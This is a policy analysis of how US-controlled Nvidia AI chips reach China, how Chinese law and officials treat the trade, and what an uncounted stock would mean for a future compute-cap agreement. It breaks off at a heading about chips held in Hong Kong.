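# Why Beijing may tolerate smuggled AI chips, and what it would cost to count them later

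## Smuggled chips, the two countries' laws, and what a compute cap would need

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Many reach China anyway through intermediaries, who buy them in other countries and resell them in China quite openly. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

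China has no known count of the smuggled chips. Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit computing power, and a government that promises to stay under a limit has to know how much it already has and convince others that it knows. China has made no such promise. The two questions here are whether Beijing gains by leaving the chips uncounted and what problems the missing count would cause if China later agreed to a limit.

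### Accelerators and how to count them

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs most of those at issue here: the A100, the later H100 and H200, and the newer B200. Buyers usually get them inside servers, often eight to a machine.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, and the work is usually measured in arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and real training runs get perhaps half of that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. At half speed, that would take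 a single H100 about 127 years and a thousand of them about 46 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 11,600 H100s 100 days. A few thousand smuggled chips in one building are therefore a strategic asset, while a handful matter little.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of one H100. Epoch AI measures peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. On its scale, 400 A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, while a haul of about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equals about 141,000. An estimate of computing power based on the number of chips alone can therefore be several times too high or too low. The unit also leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same peak speed, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs.

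### The American controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses for advanced computing chips bound for China. The stated purpose was to cut China off from computing power useful for surveillance and military modernization, including nuclear weapons (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800.

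A year later BIS closed that loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, and set new thresholds. The main threshold is based on "total processing performance," a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. *AI 管制前沿* (段, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, gives the main cut-off as 4,800, with lower cut-offs for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, and lists the A800 and H800 among the chips covered. BIS also targeted purchases made through other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a worldwide license requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for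 example, also needs a license.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under the new limits. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the Commerce Department required licenses for them too in April 2025. Washington reversed that decision in July. The *Financial Times* reported that traders moved more than $1 billion of banned chips into China in the intervening three months.

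BIS then loosened its controls. From January 15, 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, it considers exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The ceiling is a total processing performance of 21,000, which excludes the B200. The conditions are fairly heavy. The exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, a laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The day before the rule took effect, DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Chinese customs was not letting H200s in.

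The latest turn came in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that a chip leaves its declared buyer and heads for China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. (The text speaks of "super intelligence" chips where older rules had "artificial intelligence". A presidential order changed the term.)

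The same rule also covers chips that never enter China. Data centers anywhere in the world now need a license to rent a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and notes that data centers already doing this have 90 days to obtain a license. Before the rule, such rentals were generally lawful. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Even a complete count of the hardware inside China would miss these rented chips.

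### Illegal in Washington, mostly legal in Shenzhen

These are all American rules, and "smuggling" here means breaking them. A chip that reaches a Chinese data center in violation of US export controls is smuggled even if its importer declared it honestly to Chinese customs and paid all Chinese taxes on it.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Lawyers told the *Financial Times* in July 2025 that receiving and selling the chips is legal as long as someone pays the border tariffs, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

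Chinese legal writing is consistent with this but doesn't settle the matter. In the guide by 段 and colleagues, every risk of buying hardware comes from American law. The broadest rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone, anywhere, to buy, sell, use, store or finance a controlled item while knowing that the item is part of a breach of US export rules. A company in Shanghai can therefore break American law by using a server it bought locally, if it knows the server was smuggled. The guide is for Chinese firms operating abroad, so the absence of Chinese offenses from it is weak evidence on its own.

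China punishes smuggling severely. *两用物项出口刑事风险纵深解析与合规应对* (陈, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025), also from Han Kun, describes a Shenzhen case in which 27 people stood trial for smuggling antimony ingots, a metal with military uses, and the main offender got twelve years. But those ingots were exports on China's own control list. For an ordinary import, the offense is deceiving customs or evading tax. In one case, Chinese customs officers seized 44 refurbished graphics processors, and Zuhair's *Chinese Customs Intercepts GPU Smuggling Attempt, Capturing 44 “Refurbished” GPUs* gives tax evasion as the motive for such attempts. In another, which Neowin reported, they seized more than 5,000 graphics cards because the specifications on the labels did not match the goods. Both shipments seem to have been ordinary PC parts, not accelerators, but the same legal grounds would apply to a B200.

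So Chinese law allows the trade if the importer tells customs what is in the crate. If Beijing has quietly told customs to stop a particular model, as the reports about the H200 suggest, traders can no longer import that model lawfully, and anyone who still wants to sell it has to lie to customs or go around the border post.

### The route of one server

American prosecutions and newspaper investigations together cover most of a smuggled server's journey, though no single case shows all of it. Many of the allegations remain unproven in court.

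Smuggling starts with a sale that looks normal. A front company in Southeast Asia orders servers from an American assembler and names itself, or another local firm, as the end user. In a March 2026 case that Gerut describes, US authorities allege that three people faked end-user certificates and routed orders through phony buyers in Thailand. Nvidia also asks large customers for at least three years of company records and proof that most owners and managers are not Chinese nationals, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. The paper trail is best at this point. Nvidia and the assembler can record the model, the serial numbers and the supposed buyer, and the exporter reports a destination to the US government in its filings.

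The server arrives in a country such as Malaysia, where customs can record the import and the front company can show the machine to visitors, so someone can check the import records against the hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. BIS inspectors had already visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 and found advanced chips still in their boxes, 정 writes. The gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025.

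The next stage is diversion. In the largest prosecution so far, which concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American assembler Supermicro, prosecutors say the buying company had no room to store or use what it ordered, and that brokers sent most of the machines on to China. The Supermicro co-founder whom they accuse of running the scheme has pleaded not guilty. A freight company and a second customs office handle the crate at this stage, and they record whatever the broker wrote on the form.

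Chinese authorities get their first chance to record the server when it reaches the border. If the importer declares it honestly, customs has a description, a quantity, a value and a name. If the importer misdeclares it, customs has a false entry, and if the server never passes a checkpoint, customs has no record of it.

Next, a distributor sells it openly on China's gray market, the trade in chips outside the maker's authorized channels. Vendors have promoted B200s on TikTok and RedNote since May 2025, with testing and after-sales support included, according to Lee and Li in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. The seller has accounts, the tax office sees any invoice the seller issues, and the platform hosts the advertisement. Nvidia would normally have the best records of a machine, through repairs and support, but it says it provides neither for diverted systems.

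Finally, a data center installs the server, and its operator knows exactly what it bought. The electricity supplier can measure the load but can't tell which chips draw it, and local officials may have approved the building without asking what hardware it would hold. Several Chinese bodies could each hold part of the record, but the operator, which has the least reason to volunteer it, is the only one that can easily supply all of it.

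### Two kinds of cap

A compute cap can limit the chips a country may hold or the computation used to train any one model.

The most detailed worked example is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It relies mainly on the second kind. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, but the draft doesn't cap the national total.

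The limit on hardware helps enforce the ban on large training runs. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed they reach, times the length of the run in seconds. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need twelve days. The same sixteen would pass the lower line of 10^22 in about a week, so the hardware limit is much less useful for enforcing the monitoring rule. A thousand H100s is about 1/660 of Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled stock.

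A cap on training therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, even though it doesn't explicitly regulate who owns them. Inspectors can check how chips are used only at sites they know about, so the draft has governments locate existing chips as well as track new ones, through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work and short-notice inspections.

The need is more obvious for a cap on holdings, and an error in the first count does damage for longer. Suppose a country agrees to hold no more than 2 million H100-equivalents and declares 1.4 million, while another 600,000 sit in data centers that no ministry has counted. The country is already at its limit, but its officials may honestly believe they can buy more. Each later year's figure is the previous one plus imports and domestic production, minus exports and scrapped chips, so even if every later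 entry is perfect, the total will omit the 600,000 until they wear out.

The first figure is the baseline declaration, in which a state reports its existing holdings when it joins an agreement. The ledger keeps that figure accurate afterwards by listing accelerators by type, number, owner and location. Type matters because a B200 has the computing power of several A100s, and location matters because the draft treaty allows 16 chips in each of ten cities but not 160 in one unmonitored room. Inspectors can check any entry by visiting its address. It is harder for them to check that the list is complete, because they have no address to visit for a chip that nobody listed.

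## The view that Beijing gains by not recording smuggled chips

A government that might one day have to declare its chips has reason to start counting early, but China has no known count. One explanation is deliberate non-recording, in which officials could collect the information, or combine what different offices already hold, but choose not to because they think having a list is more dangerous than lacking one. The case for deliberate non-recording is stronger than it first appears.

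### What the chips bring in and what a list would give away

The chips are valuable to China. DeepSeek reportedly developed its next model on smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the newer B300. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and after the installations passed inspection, the machines were taken apart and shipped to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that even the older H200 has capabilities Chinese chips can't yet match, especially in training.

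Large companies can get this benefit without buying chips themselves. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes a startup that built a data center in Guizhou province with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers, or some 5,600 chips at eight per server. The startup rents all of them to one big internet company, whose name need not appear on any purchase order. A proper record of the chips would have to link that company to the startup.

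Such names would be very useful to US officials. The US government put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its export blacklist in March 2023, but Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, stayed off the list and kept buying from Nvidia. In the year from December 2024, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of goods from Aivres, 정 writes, and people familiar with the trade said much of the hardware went on to China. Arrangements like this last until someone in Washington connects the companies involved, and a Chinese list of owners would reveal many of those connections.

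A Chinese record of smuggled chips would also help US prosecutors. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that willful violations now carry the risk of significant prison time. With serial numbers from China, investigators could trace chips back from their destination. They could also use the record to prove the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires, because a buyer's written statement of where a server came from would be strong evidence of it.

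Some of the names on a list of buyers would embarrass the state itself. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* concerns a company owned by the central government. TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) reports that public tenders had already exposed military buyers by early 2024. Without a list, the government can at least deny knowing the extent of these purchases.

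### Theories of useful ignorance

There is a respectable literature on the benefits of not knowing, but its main texts cover situations other than a state ignoring a foreign law.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up information or freedom of action. A threat has no effect on someone who can't hear it, and a compulsory secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted. Similarly, if American negotiators demanded a list of chip buyers in return for lower tariffs, a Chinese ministry without one would have nothing to hand over, so it wouldn't have to refuse.

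The comparison with the secret ballot is weaker than it looks, because the ballot depends on secrecy that is permanent and known to everyone. Beijing could order a count of its chips at any time, and Washington would probably suspect that it already had one. The secret ballot also stops voters from selling their votes, because they can't prove how they voted. A government with no records could likewise struggle to prove that it was keeping a promise about its chips, if it later wanted to trade that promise for something.

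*The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), by the sociologist Linsey McGoey, deals more directly with deniability. It treats ignorance as a resource that organizations use, among other things, to escape blame after something goes wrong. Its main case is the American drug regulator's approval of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Afterward, regulators, doctors and the manufacturer all had reasons to show how little they had known. A drug regulator answers for what it knew under its own country's rules, but Chinese customs officers don't answer to the US Commerce Department. In the Chinese case, the companies that bought the chips are the ones in legal danger, and they know what they bought. Official ignorance would protect them only because there would be no official record of the chips.

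The third idea is forbearance, which the political scientist Alisha Holland defines in *Forbearance* (2016) as intentional and revocable nonenforcement of the law. She studied street vendors and squatters in Latin American cities, whom politicians left alone because they wanted poor people's votes. To tell forbearance from weakness, she examined whether enforcement varied with politicians' interests or with enforcers' resources.

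Strictly speaking, a state can forbear only from enforcing its own law, so Beijing isn't showing forbearance when it ignores a breach of US export controls. The concept does apply if a server entered China on a false declaration, or if customs has orders to stop a particular chip model, because officials would then be overlooking a breach of Chinese rules. Officials can also forbear while knowing exactly what they are tolerating, as a mayor does with street vendors. Holland's theory could therefore explain why Beijing tolerates the trade, but not why it doesn't record the chips.

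### When keeping no record would pay

The argument comes down to a comparison of costs. In a simple model, made up here for illustration, authorities keep no record when

pL > qC + G

Here p is the chance that a record leaks, and L is the loss if it does. On the other side, q is the chance that China later agrees to a compute cap, C is the extra cost of counting late, and G is the benefit of oversight today, such as catching tax evasion or planning electricity supply.

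The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a leak of the record would cost China $10 billion in sanctions, prosecutions and embarrassment, and has a 20% chance of happening over five years. The expected loss is $2 billion. Suppose also that a cap has a 10% chance of arriving in that time, that counting the chips late would add $5 billion to the cost, and that the oversight a record allows is worth $500 million. The expected benefit of keeping a record is then $1 billion, half the expected loss from a leak, so the authorities are better off without one.

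If nothing else changed, any of these would reverse the choice:

- The chance of a leak falls below 10%.
- The chance of a cap rises above 30%.
- The extra cost of counting late rises above $15 billion.
- Oversight becomes worth more than $1.5 billion.

So a state that trusts its own secrecy, or takes the prospect of a cap seriously, should keep the record.

Only the loss that the record adds counts in the model, and investigators already expose buyers without a Chinese record. The *Financial Times* traced the Megaspeed route using company filings and about a dozen sources, and named a Shanghai company as a major distributor. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in government records and trade data covering only six months. One Shenzhen middleman in the 财经杂志 investigation looks for B300 buyers by searching public customs and tax information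 for trading companies that suddenly pay a lot of tax and declare technology products, though after two months he hadn't closed a deal. If half of the $10 billion loss would happen without the record, the expected loss from the record drops to $1 billion, and not keeping one no longer has an advantage.

Another assumption in the model is that a record must contain names. A confidential total by chip type and province would be of little use to a prosecutor. Suppose a leak of this total would cost $2 billion and has a 20 percent chance of happening, for an expected loss of $400 million. If the total provides only half the benefits of a full ledger, or $500 million, the authorities should keep it. Fear of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of any count, though a decent one for the lack of a named list. Outsiders also could not tell if a ministry were secretly keeping such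 a total.

A Chinese agency could easily decline to keep a record that would benefit China as a whole, because the harms and benefits would fall on different groups. A leak would hurt the technology companies and the foreign ministry, while tax officials and industrial planners would benefit from oversight. The difficulties of counting late would fall on whoever has to negotiate a cap years from now.

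### Customs officers who wanted the duty

The best evidence of tolerance is that Chinese customs used to do little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reported this, along with a change of course in autumn 2025.

This is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't record smuggled chips, though, and arguably it points the other way. Importers have to file a declaration to pay duty, and an agency that wanted to avoid knowing about imports would be unlikely to require one. In the later campaign, some officials investigated whether companies had made false declarations in the past, which they could do only because customs had kept the paperwork.

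The deals in the 财经杂志 investigation leave similar traces. One B300 contract from September 2026 quotes a price of 10.3 million yuan, including tax. In another deal, for AMD chips that the United States also controls, the parties argued over the 13% value-added tax because the seller would cover only 10%. The brokers then couldn't get foreign currency out of their company account to pay the seller, so they handed the deal to a mainland trading company that could take the buyer's yuan, pay the seller abroad and handle the customs declaration. If that deal went ahead as described, the tax office, a bank and customs would each have some record of it.

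One man who arranges purchases for Chinese companies told the magazine that importers must state clearly what the goods are and where they came from. But the Shenzhen middleman said B300s now enter in disguise, under all sorts of buyers' names. He found it plausible that a local fire-safety association might want one, though the supposed buyer stopped responding when he asked for proof of funds. Such entries give the state bad records, but traders falsify them for their own reasons, and no official has to order it.

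### An open market with rising prices

Sellers were more careful in June 2023, when vendors in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's huge electronics market, didn't advertise banned chips but would supply small numbers of A100s to customers who asked discreetly. The Japan Times (2023) found two who wanted $20,000 a chip, twice the usual price. By 2025, several people in the trade were using the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye, close one eye," which means turning a blind eye, according to *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware reviewer Gamers Nexus. This shows what traders thought officials were doing, and traders could lose money if they were wrong, but they were guessing at the motive like everyone else.

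In November 2026 the *Washington Post* found Huaqiangbei sellers offering advanced Nvidia chips alongside smartwatches and drones. The *Post* noted that the market is a few miles from the state villa where Trump and Xi had met the week before (quoted in Political Wire, *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China*, 2026). One vendor told the *Post* that he also sells to Russians and Iranians (Stan, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). It is hard to believe that no official in Shenzhen knows about these sales.

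Sellers of whole B300 servers are more nervous. They like to have several middlemen between themselves and the buyer, partly because they fear being reported. One warehouse near the Hong Kong border made visitors leave their phones outside. The 财经杂志 investigation warns that people who help bring in smuggled servers risk becoming accomplices to smuggling even under Chinese law. Tolerance of smuggling on that scale evidently has limits, or at least the traders aren't sure how far it extends.

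Prices have risen greatly. The American factory price of a B300 server is about $550,000. Dollar figures below are converted from yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Date in 2026 | Asking price in mainland China | Multiple of the factory price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| September | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
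| End of October | over 20 million yuan ($3.0 million), Blackwell server, model not given | 5.4 | AsiaOne |
| Early December | $3 million | 5.5 | *South China Morning Post* |

The December figure comes from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which also reports that Shenzhen resellers had no B300s left and that buyers who needed a machine immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. Rents show the same split. The rent for a B300 rose by nearly 10% in China after the American remote-access rule of mid-November, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Stan reports that sellers were meanwhile offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers renting to Chinese companies.

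In 2024, renting a server with eight A100s cost less in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, so chips were evidently getting in without much trouble. The current five-fold markup suggests that they are now much harder to bring in. American enforcement is an obvious possible cause, but it can't easily explain the price of the H200. Washington has allowed some H200 sales since January, and about 600,000 of the chips are sitting in Hong Kong. Yet an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland at the end of October, around three times its price a year earlier. Beijing's own refusal to approve large imports must account for much of that. Even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to James (2026) in *China black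 market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

High prices for smuggled chips are consistent with Beijing keeping a complete secret record of them or no record at all. But they do make it more plausible that poor records are unintentional. When a single server can sell for $2 million more than it cost at the factory, traders can afford to deceive or bribe many people, and officials may fail to record chips they wanted to record.

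### What Chinese officials say about smuggling

Reporters repeatedly asked the foreign ministry about Nvidia chips in November 2026, and it told them little. When asked on November 9 about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China's position was consistent and suggested asking "the competent authorities," according to 孟's *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (2026). On November 12, spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about H200s that a Chinese university had reportedly bought. She said, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," and objected to American "discriminatory lists," according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She gave a similar answer the next day about Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center. On November 17, Guo was asked about Megaspeed's alleged diversion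 of chips to China and repeated that the position was consistent.

Officials said much more about American law. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo on the same day calling the new US rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction," meaning that Washington was applying its laws outside its territory. The commerce ministry accused Washington of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither article quotes either ministry denying that chips are diverted to China.

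Mao's answers are what McGoey's theory would lead one to expect, and they cost nothing. A spokesperson can honestly be unaware of a purchase that customs has on file, provided nobody tells her. For that kind of deniability Beijing only has to keep the foreign ministry out of the loop, so it gives no reason for the whole state to go without a record. Guo's advice to ask the competent authorities even implies that somebody might know. (When Reuters asked the industry ministry and the state planning commission, neither responded.)

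### Deliberate or merely indifferent

Most of this evidence would fit equally well if Chinese officials just didn't care whether the chips were smuggled. They regard the American controls as illegitimate, and a customs service has no ordinary reason to record whether an import broke another country's export law. Indifferent officials would also collect the duty, let the shops stay open and tell reporters that they aren't aware of the situation. If someone thought the two explanations equally likely and expected lax border checks 90% of the time under either, learning that the checks were lax shouldn't change their view.

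China's lack of a chip register is not suspicious in itself. Washington wrote the export rules and didn't have one either, so Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, urged BIS to create a registry of controlled chips outside the United States. They also expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023, with a plausible range of 25 to 5,000. A few hundred chips would give a government little reason to build a national register, and the trade may have grown beyond that before any official decided whether to record it.

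Their term "China-linked actors" includes people the Chinese state "tacitly endorsed" as well as those it employs. That is sensible for estimating how many chips might get through, but it does not address motive. The state's silence about smuggling can look like endorsement even when the state is simply not interested.

Evidence that officials went out of their way not to know about smuggled chips would point to deliberate non-recording, since indifferent officials would let routine records accumulate and never look at them. The duty payments, tax-inclusive contracts and old customs declarations look more like records left by indifferent officials. On present evidence, indifference to the American rules explains the period before autumn 2025 better than deliberate non-recording does, although some officials may have noticed that the lack of a list was convenient.

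Direct evidence of intent would look something like this:

- an instruction telling customs officers to leave out the model numbers of accelerators while still recording them for comparable goods
- a data center survey whose drafts asked about foreign chips and whose final version, on orders from above, did not
- minutes of a meeting at which officials turned down a proposed register because it might leak
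- credible testimony from someone who received such an order

No such document or testimony has come to light. Deleting a public tender after reporters find it would not be enough, because this hides the information from foreigners while the agency can keep its own copy. The state can still know exactly what it has.

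## The view that Beijing knows about the chips and restricts them when it wants to

On this view, Beijing knows roughly who is buying which chips, and it tolerates the trade until the trade interferes with a higher priority. Even if officials don't care whether a chip was sold in violation of American law, they may still care a great deal that it is American. Between July 2025 and September 2026, at least four Chinese government bodies acted to discourage, block or ration purchases of Nvidia chips, usually one model at a time.

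### Catching up and self-reliance

Beijing has two conflicting aims. Its AI companies need the best available chips to catch up with American rivals. But Chinese chipmakers need customers, and a company that can buy as many Nvidia chips as it likes has little reason to buy Huawei's. A lot of money is at stake. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China in one quarter before Washington restricted them in April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*.

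The government's spending plans favor self-reliance. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) describes a five-year data center program worth about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion), in which domestic companies are to supply at least 80% of core technology such as chips. Companies are moving more slowly. Gao also reports a survey of 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, who planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%, with more than half still going to foreign chips.

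If officials were balancing the two aims, they would probably block the Nvidia chips that Huawei can match and let in better ones sparingly, mainly for training. They have done roughly that, apart from a period in early 2026.

### The internet regulator and the ports in 2025

Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. According to the official account carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC pointed to American lawmakers who wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) reports that one of them, Representative Bill Foster, had proposed the tracking in May to stop smuggling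 to China. So the CAC was following at least part of the American debate about smuggling and disliked one of the proposed remedies. But it objected to foreigners being able to locate chips inside China, and it could still want its own list of them.

Chinese authorities then took a gentler step. Over several weeks, they sent companies notices discouraging the use of H20s, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Although this was only guidance, the pushback led Nvidia to take China sales out of its third-quarter forecast, as Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported.

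In mid-September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip, which can also do AI work, to stay within the American limits. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* adds that these companies then told their suppliers to stop all work on it.

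It isn't clear which Nvidia chips this order covered. The *Financial Times* first reported that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October the *Financial Times* again described an order to stop buying all Nvidia products. Bloomberg's own sources mentioned only the RTX Pro 6000D, so the narrower version is better supported.

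Customs then sent teams of officers to major ports in autumn 2025 to make strict checks on chip shipments, in coordination with the CAC, according to the *Financial Times*. At first the officers were keeping out the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both of which Washington allowed. Three people described these checks, but only one said that officers later extended them to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. That claim has some support from an investigation of Tower Research, an American trading firm, for allegedly smuggling hardware that included advanced chips. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* account, according to the Hong Kong paper The Standard.

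Before that autumn, customs let chips through if importers paid the duty. The policy reversed quickly, and the same officers at the same ports could identify H20s once told to. This suggests that the earlier laxity was a choice, at least for goods that importers declared honestly.

### ByteDance and the H200

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. In November 2025, regulators barred it from using them in new data centers, two employees told The Information, a technology publication. The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports* also mentions a broader rule requiring new data centers with state funding to use domestic chips. Unlike an import ban, which customs officers alone can enforce, a ban on using chips works only if regulators can find out what ByteDance installs.

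The H200 was harder to turn down because it has about six times the performance of the H20. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. In early January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that purchase orders implied Beijing's approval. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) included that remark alongside news that Chinese officials had asked some companies to stop ordering.

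A week later Huang looked wrong. Customs was refusing the H200, and officials had summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Standard. One person called the instruction "basically a ban for now." The officials gave no reasons and didn't say whether the ban was formal or how long it would last. Reuters could not tell whether Beijing wanted to help its own chipmakers, hadn't made up its mind, or wanted something to trade in talks with Washington.

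The halt held for about six months. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then Beijing was already planning to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. Analysts in the article saw this as a compromise that would "temporarily ease" the shortage of training chips while domestic makers improved theirs. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, AsiaOne reports, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

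By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). At half their peak speed, 10,000 H200s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. That is enough to be useful for a company's most important model, but most of its other work would have to run on other hardware. Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* adds that buyers needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.

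In September 2026 the industry ministry told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to report their plans to buy the RTX PRO 5500, another workstation chip, and told some that it meant to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). This report also came from The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

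Apart from the CAC's summons, nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. But several news organizations had their own sources, and the shipments Kessler described to Congress were about as small as one would expect if the reports of a halt were true.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

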